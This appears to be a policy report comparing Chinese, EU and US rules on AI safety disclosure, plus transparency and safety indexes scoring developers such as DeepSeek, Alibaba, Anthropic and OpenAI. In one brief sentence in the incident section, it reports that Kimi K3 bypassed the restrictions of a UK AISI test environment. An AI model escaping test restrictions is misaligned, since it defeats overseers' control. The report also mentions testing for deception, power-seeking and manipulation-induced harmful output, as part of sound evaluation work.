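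Many of these questions concern political content, and the tests provide little evidence of whether a model could help design a weapon. A registered service has passed a minimum standard, but the public can't tell whether it scored 91% or 99%. CSET, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), questions how strictly the authorities can enforce the tougher requirements while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

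#### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

China's guidance on severe risks is broader than its binding rules. The standards committee TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and may develop in ways people cannot predict or control. The framework includes safety guidelines for developers and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

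Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the previous version was not binding. They compare it with NIST's voluntary risk framework, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. After version 1.0, TC260 took only four months to draft a list of the technical standards needed to implement it, and rules for labelling AI-generated content were among the first to take effect. Version 3.0 may likewise be a better guide to future requirements than to present ones.

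China has begun drafting a compulsory national standard on the safety of AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). For now, regular red-teaming of the most advanced models is not compulsory. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) summarises the view of Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, that the system depends mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

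#### Voluntary commitments and CAICT's tests

The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association, has tried to fill part of this gap with voluntary pledges. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised among other things to test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about their safety practices. Another 13 signed commitments on AI agents in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The pledges resemble the voluntary promises Western developers made before SB 53. A customer can quote them to a developer that publishes no safety results, but no regulator fines companies for breaking them.

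The alliance works with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank that runs some of the country's most regular safety tests. In July 2025 CAICT published results from tests of safety in programming for 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
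| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT did not name the two high-risk models. They could be both of DeepSeek's models or neither, so the results give a buyer almost no help in choosing between the three companies. The results are more informative about the industry as a whole. In another issue, AI Safety in China reported that CAICT found most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

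Other CAICT findings have the same weakness. ChinAI reports that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to manipulate it, but gives no underlying rates, so readers can't tell how serious the rise was. The model is named, however, in a joint test with Ant Group, which found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories.

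More companies probably take part when results are anonymous, since they won't lose customers over a bad result. But anonymity also removes much of the commercial pressure to improve. CAICT could preserve some of that pressure and some of the incentive to take part by giving each company a few months to fix its model, then publishing the original and new results with names.

CAICT's published results have also covered less than it planned. Its first benchmark in 2024 included questions about whether a model seeks power, but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination (invented facts), according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. Version 2.0, from February 2026, adds deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, but the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these subjects. Companies had to register to take part, so even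 a list naming the participants would omit those that did not register.

### Do China's export controls limit disclosure?

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies. The proposal covers the core technology of any large model that used at least 10^26 operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety. "Core technology" includes the weights, source code, architecture and methods for making training more efficient, so the restrictions would cover some of what a good technical report contains.

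The restrictions were still a draft on 17 November, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. But since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies before making them, and also register those already under way.

The ministry wants to allow open-weight releases. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, and new open-source releases would get automatic licences, according to the official answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Access to a model through an API, the interface that other software uses to send it requests, would need no licence.

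Releases have continued so far. A state broadcaster's account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration, along with open-source releases and overseas licensing, by 22 October (ITHome, *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, although the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the proposed limit.

The main uncertainty is how automatic the licences would be. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences for technology, and that those for goods usually take ten working days. A delay of that length would be a minor obstacle. However, the ministries could later use the same procedure to delay or block a release. The licensing rules could also cover more than models. Colville gives the example of DeepInfer, software for making models run faster that DeepSeek published in October.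 It might count as restricted technology because it supports a very widely used model.

Most of the information needed to judge a model is not on the list. Nothing in the proposal suggests that Moonshot would need a licence to publish its reasoning effort, token budget, prices or safety scores. Details of training methods and training data are more likely to cause difficulty. The proposal would also restrict models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could threaten national security or the economy. The restriction would not apply if the data were lawfully public or made up no more than 0.1% of the total and met further conditions. A developer unsure whether its data fall into this category has a reason to describe them vaguely.

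### What each system makes public

The table below covers the duties of developers of the most advanced models. "Public" can mean that only a summary is published, and the American column combines the state laws.

| Item | EU | United States (California and New York) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation settings | Regulator only, without a fixed list of settings | Not required | Not required for ability benchmarks |
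| Training data | Public summary; details for the regulator only | Public description under AB 2013 | Regulator only |
| Compute or cost | Compute: regulator only. Cost: not required | Not required | Not required |
| Safety tests | Regulator only; public summary in some cases | Public summary | Regulator only |
| Incidents | Regulator only | Regulator only | Regulator only, under general cybersecurity rules |

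These legal differences affect how a reader should interpret a missing document. OpenAI has to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment when it releases a model like GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot has no such duty for Kimi K3.1 Pro in China, where safety assessments go to the regulator, and probably none in California, because the model is likely too small. The EU may require a report from both companies, but doesn't normally publish it. The law therefore explains part of the difference between the companies' public safety documents, which isn't due only to how seriously each company takes safety. However, Western developers published system cards before SB 53, and Moonshot could also publish one voluntarily.

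The EU summary is the closest thing to a common document on training data, since both American and Chinese developers must publish it. A buyer comparing a Chinese model with an American one should look for it first. The largest omission from the legal requirements is cost. No developer has to publish chip-hours or spending on failed experiments, so the confusion over DeepSeek's training costs could easily happen again.

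The incident rules also don't cover some events that would interest customers. In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a UK AISI test environment, and the public learned of it from researchers, according to The Standard. The EU and California mostly define reportable incidents by serious harm, so a harmless escape during a test would probably not have to be reported.

None of these laws requires a developer to publish settings detailed enough for an outsider to rerun a benchmark. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires the technical documentation for models with systemic risk to describe the evaluation methods, criteria and results, and the AI Office can ask for more. But the Act does not list the harness, reasoning effort, token budget or number of attempts, and outside testers have no right to see the documentation. The Code of Practice requires more rigour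 for safety evaluations, but developers advertise other tests at a launch. NIST's draft guidance covers many of the settings the Act omits, but it is voluntary.

The EU could close much of this gap without a new law by adding the settings to the Model Documentation Form and asking signatories to publish those fields for any score they advertise. These settings reveal little about how a developer trained its model. Chinese developers that have not signed the code could publish the same fields voluntarily, and Moonshot's footnotes for Kimi K3 already contain several of them.

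## How Chinese and Western developers score on disclosure

The law makes so little public that outsiders mostly know what developers choose to publish. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compare these disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the December 2025 edition, DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26, below Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Both Chinese companies score higher than all three when only the items most useful for comparing reasoning models are counted.

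### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave each company one point or none on each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 cover what happens after release, from usage statistics to whistleblower protection. Each indicator has a definition and an example of an answer that would earn the point.

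The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own flagship models, and the team wrote reports on six more companies from public documents, which an AI agent also searched. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Companies could then respond to their scores, and their responses raised the scores by almost 10 points on average.

### The December 2025 results

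Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre that houses the index, lists the model scored for each company and the author of each report.

| Company | Model | Weights | Report written by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (US) | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer (US) | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs (Israel) | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 |
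| Google (US) | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon (US) | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI (US) | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek (China) | R1 | Open | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta (US) | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral (France) | Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney (US) | V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |
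| xAI (US) | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |

The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, but much of that fall comes from changes to the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some existing indicators also became stricter. A company could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

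The set of companies scored also changed, and the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports enough year-on-year changes to show that the nine companies scored in both years fell by only five or six points on average. That smaller fall reflects both stricter marking and companies disclosing less. For example, on an indicator that had not changed, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025.

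The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

### What five developers disclosed

The next table compares the two Chinese companies with the three leading US developers. Some entries follow from a company's total points in a group of indicators.

| Disclosure | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed architecture | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Downloadable weights | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
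| Amount of training data | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training hardware and duration | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Abilities targeted in post-training | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Code and prompts to rerun ability tests | No | No | No | No | No |
| Overlap between training data and tests | No | No | No | No | No |
| Results of risk tests at release | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Names of outside risk testers | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
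| Evidence that safeguards work | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

DeepSeek and Alibaba revealed more about how they built their models, while Anthropic and OpenAI revealed more about safety tests. Google did neither, and told the researchers that computing power figures, combined with details such as the architecture, could help competitors or attackers reverse-engineer its approach. Anthropic called 27 of the 100 items proprietary.

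A "No" for risk tests can mean the results came late. DeepSeek's safety results appeared in *Nature* eight months after it released R1. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Google was also slow to publish its Gemini 2.5 documents, which led British lawmakers to question whether it had kept its public commitments. Fortune reported that the first model card had only six pages.

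Users can read the full reasoning of R1 and Qwen 3, whereas Anthropic usually shows only a summary. Anthropic still earned the point for making intermediate text available to users.

On training data, the scores can be a poor guide to how much a company disclosed. The first indicator asks which of seven methods a company used to acquire data, such as crawling the web, buying licences or generating text with a model. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned the point with the general list of sources in its Claude 4 system card. The other four companies missed it:

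- Google wrote that it used "most of these industry methods" and gave examples of the data, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* notes.
- OpenAI's answer for o3, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, listed the same broad sources as its later system card for GPT-5.
- Alibaba disclosed 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, including synthetic data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*.
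- DeepSeek named web pages and e-books, but did not separate crawled pages from existing datasets or fully explain the data used to turn V3 into R1, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*.

These decisions are defensible because the indicator covers only methods, but a reader judging a benchmark score learns more from DeepSeek's answer than from Anthropic's. DeepSeek did earn points for describing which models produced its synthetic data and why it needed that data, the information most relevant to distillation. It earned none for its web crawler's name, which someone had requested on the company's public code page without getting a reply.

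### How far to trust the scores

Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing the water used in training adds as much to a developer's score as disclosing the overlap between training data and test questions. A buyer who suspects that a model's test results are inflated needs to know about the overlap and can ignore the water use.

Yes-or-no marking also gives no credit for useful partial answers. DeepSeek earned no point for the computing power used in training, even though it had published its chip-hours. Wan and colleagues describe Meta's disclosure on Llama 4 as a step backwards because Meta no longer gave the number of chips. But Meta reported 7.38 million chip-hours, which is the better figure for comparing training costs.

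A low-scoring company can earn a large share of its points from policy documents. xAI earned 12 of its 14 points in the groups covering release, acceptable use, model behaviour and protections for customers. Every company earned a point for its terms of use and another for its change log.

A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks some information and naming who has it. This probably helps suppliers such as IBM and Writer, whose business customers hold much of the usage data. IBM also wrote nearly all its answers in the format of the examples the researchers supplied. Its score of 95 therefore slightly overstates how much it discloses, though many of its answers are useful. For example, it reported that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, of which only $2 million went to the final pretraining run. DeepSeek has never published such a breakdown for its research and experiments.

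Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those that didn't. Writing a report seems to raise a company's score a great deal, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because secretive companies may be less willing to write one. Neither of the two Chinese companies wrote a report. They averaged 29 points, compared with 23 for the four Western companies that didn't write one.

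Some important developers have no score in the index. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, did not respond to the researchers. Nvidia declined to take part, although it publishes most of the training data for its Nemotron models. Moonshot also has no score.

The researchers may also have missed some Chinese disclosures. A Chinese speaker did an extra round of searching, but the evidence on Alibaba was still hard to find. The researchers and the AI agent each found relevant information on 16 indicators that the other had missed, more differences in total than for any other company. Both searches may have missed some of Alibaba's disclosures.

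Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their criteria may assume Western practices. Chinese companies may, for example, work with their government through channels that the indicator on government coordination doesn't capture. DeepSeek and Alibaba passed none of the 19 indicators on usage, impact and monitoring after release. Some of those failures may be due to criteria that don't suit Chinese companies, but a company in any country can publish usage figures or a policy for reporting security flaws.

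The scored models are also old, and OpenAI and Google have since published the EU's required training-data summaries for newer ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports more than 1 million hours of audio and between 10,000 and 1 million hours of video. Google (2026) gives January 2025 as the knowledge cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro. The ranges are broad, but the summaries could raise both companies' scores in a future edition, because the researchers aligned their data indicators with the EU template.

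### A recount for reasoning models

The recount below includes only the seven groups of indicators most relevant to comparing reasoning models. The points are calculated from the percentages that Wan and colleagues published for each group.

| Group (number of indicators) | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition (12) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Data properties (5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
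| Computing power (9) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model information (4) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model access (4) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ability tests (4) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk tests (5) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Recount (43)** | **15** | **11** | **10** | **9** | **5** |
| **Full index (100)** | **32** | **26** | **46** | **41** | **35** |

DeepSeek moves from fourth to first among the five, and Alibaba from fifth to second. The computing power group includes energy, water and carbon, which matter little for this purpose, but all five companies scored zero on all three.

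The result depends on which groups of indicators are included. Nine more indicators, on safeguards built into the model and on its intended behaviour, could reasonably be added. With them, DeepSeek has 19 points, Anthropic 18, Google 14, Alibaba 13 and OpenAI 12. OpenAI is last with or without these indicators. DeepSeek's one-point lead over Anthropic means little, because two researchers disagreed on about a tenth of the original scoring decisions.

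Anthropic leads DeepSeek by 14 points on the full index and by the same margin on the 24 indicators that cover usage, impact, monitoring and protections after release. These indicators matter to a company building a product on the model, but they do little to help someone check a benchmark score. For someone worried about models helping with weapons, the relevant results are the risk tests, not the totals, and Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly ahead there.

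### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices, and disclosure is only one part of the grade. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence until 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts then graded each area against absolute standards, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is an average on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

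| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Current harms | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | D | C- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | D- | No |
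| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | No |

The information-sharing grade is narrower than its name suggests. Two of its ten indicators cover the standing instructions and behaviour rules that a developer gives its model, two cover incidents and extreme risks, and one covers the company's position on regulation. The other five count voluntary commitments and similar steps, such as signing the EU's Code of Practice, endorsing a statement on superintelligence or answering the institute's own survey. None covers evaluation settings, training data or costs. The institute did not grade Moonshot, but the company's detailed footnotes on Kimi K3 would have added almost nothing to its grade here.

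The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. Answering may have raised their scores, or companies that care more about safety may be more willing to answer. Z.ai answered but scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba, which did not.

The grades for current harms depend less on what companies choose to publish, because they are based partly on outside safety benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than Meta and xAI on current harms, but both failed on risk assessment, where the evidence includes developers' own tests for dangerous abilities.

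One of the seven experts works in China. The institute acknowledges that the ratings for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation, because none of the three has published a safety framework.

### What published safety frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

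The standard is demanding for a young industry, but companies could score much higher by copying each other. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Governance had the largest gap between this combined score (75%) and the median (20%). Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk officer was also zero.

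Vague wording makes many of the commitments hard to check. Most companies say they "may consider" important steps such as a pause in development, or will take them "as appropriate". All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Some weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had promised, so a company could act more or less cautiously than its framework requires.

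The lack of a framework is a gap in Chinese developers' disclosures, but a Western framework may contain few commitments that outsiders can hold the company to. Buyers can check whether a framework names a specific test, the result that triggers a safeguard, and a person with the authority to stop a release.

### Differences within each region

A developer's country is a poor predictor of how much the developer discloses. US companies' scores on the transparency index span 81 points, from IBM at the top to xAI and Midjourney at the bottom, while the US average is only 14 points above the Chinese average. Without IBM, the difference is 7.5 points. In the recount, IBM has 42 of 43 points, Meta and DeepSeek each have 15, and xAI and Mistral each have two.

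DeepSeek and Alibaba are much more alike, with the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. But two companies are too few to represent China, and Moonshot's and Z.ai's practices may differ. xAI, the American developer of Grok, has the same result as Alibaba on 84 indicators but matches Anthropic, also American, on only 64. This is partly because companies that disclose little tend to miss the same indicators.
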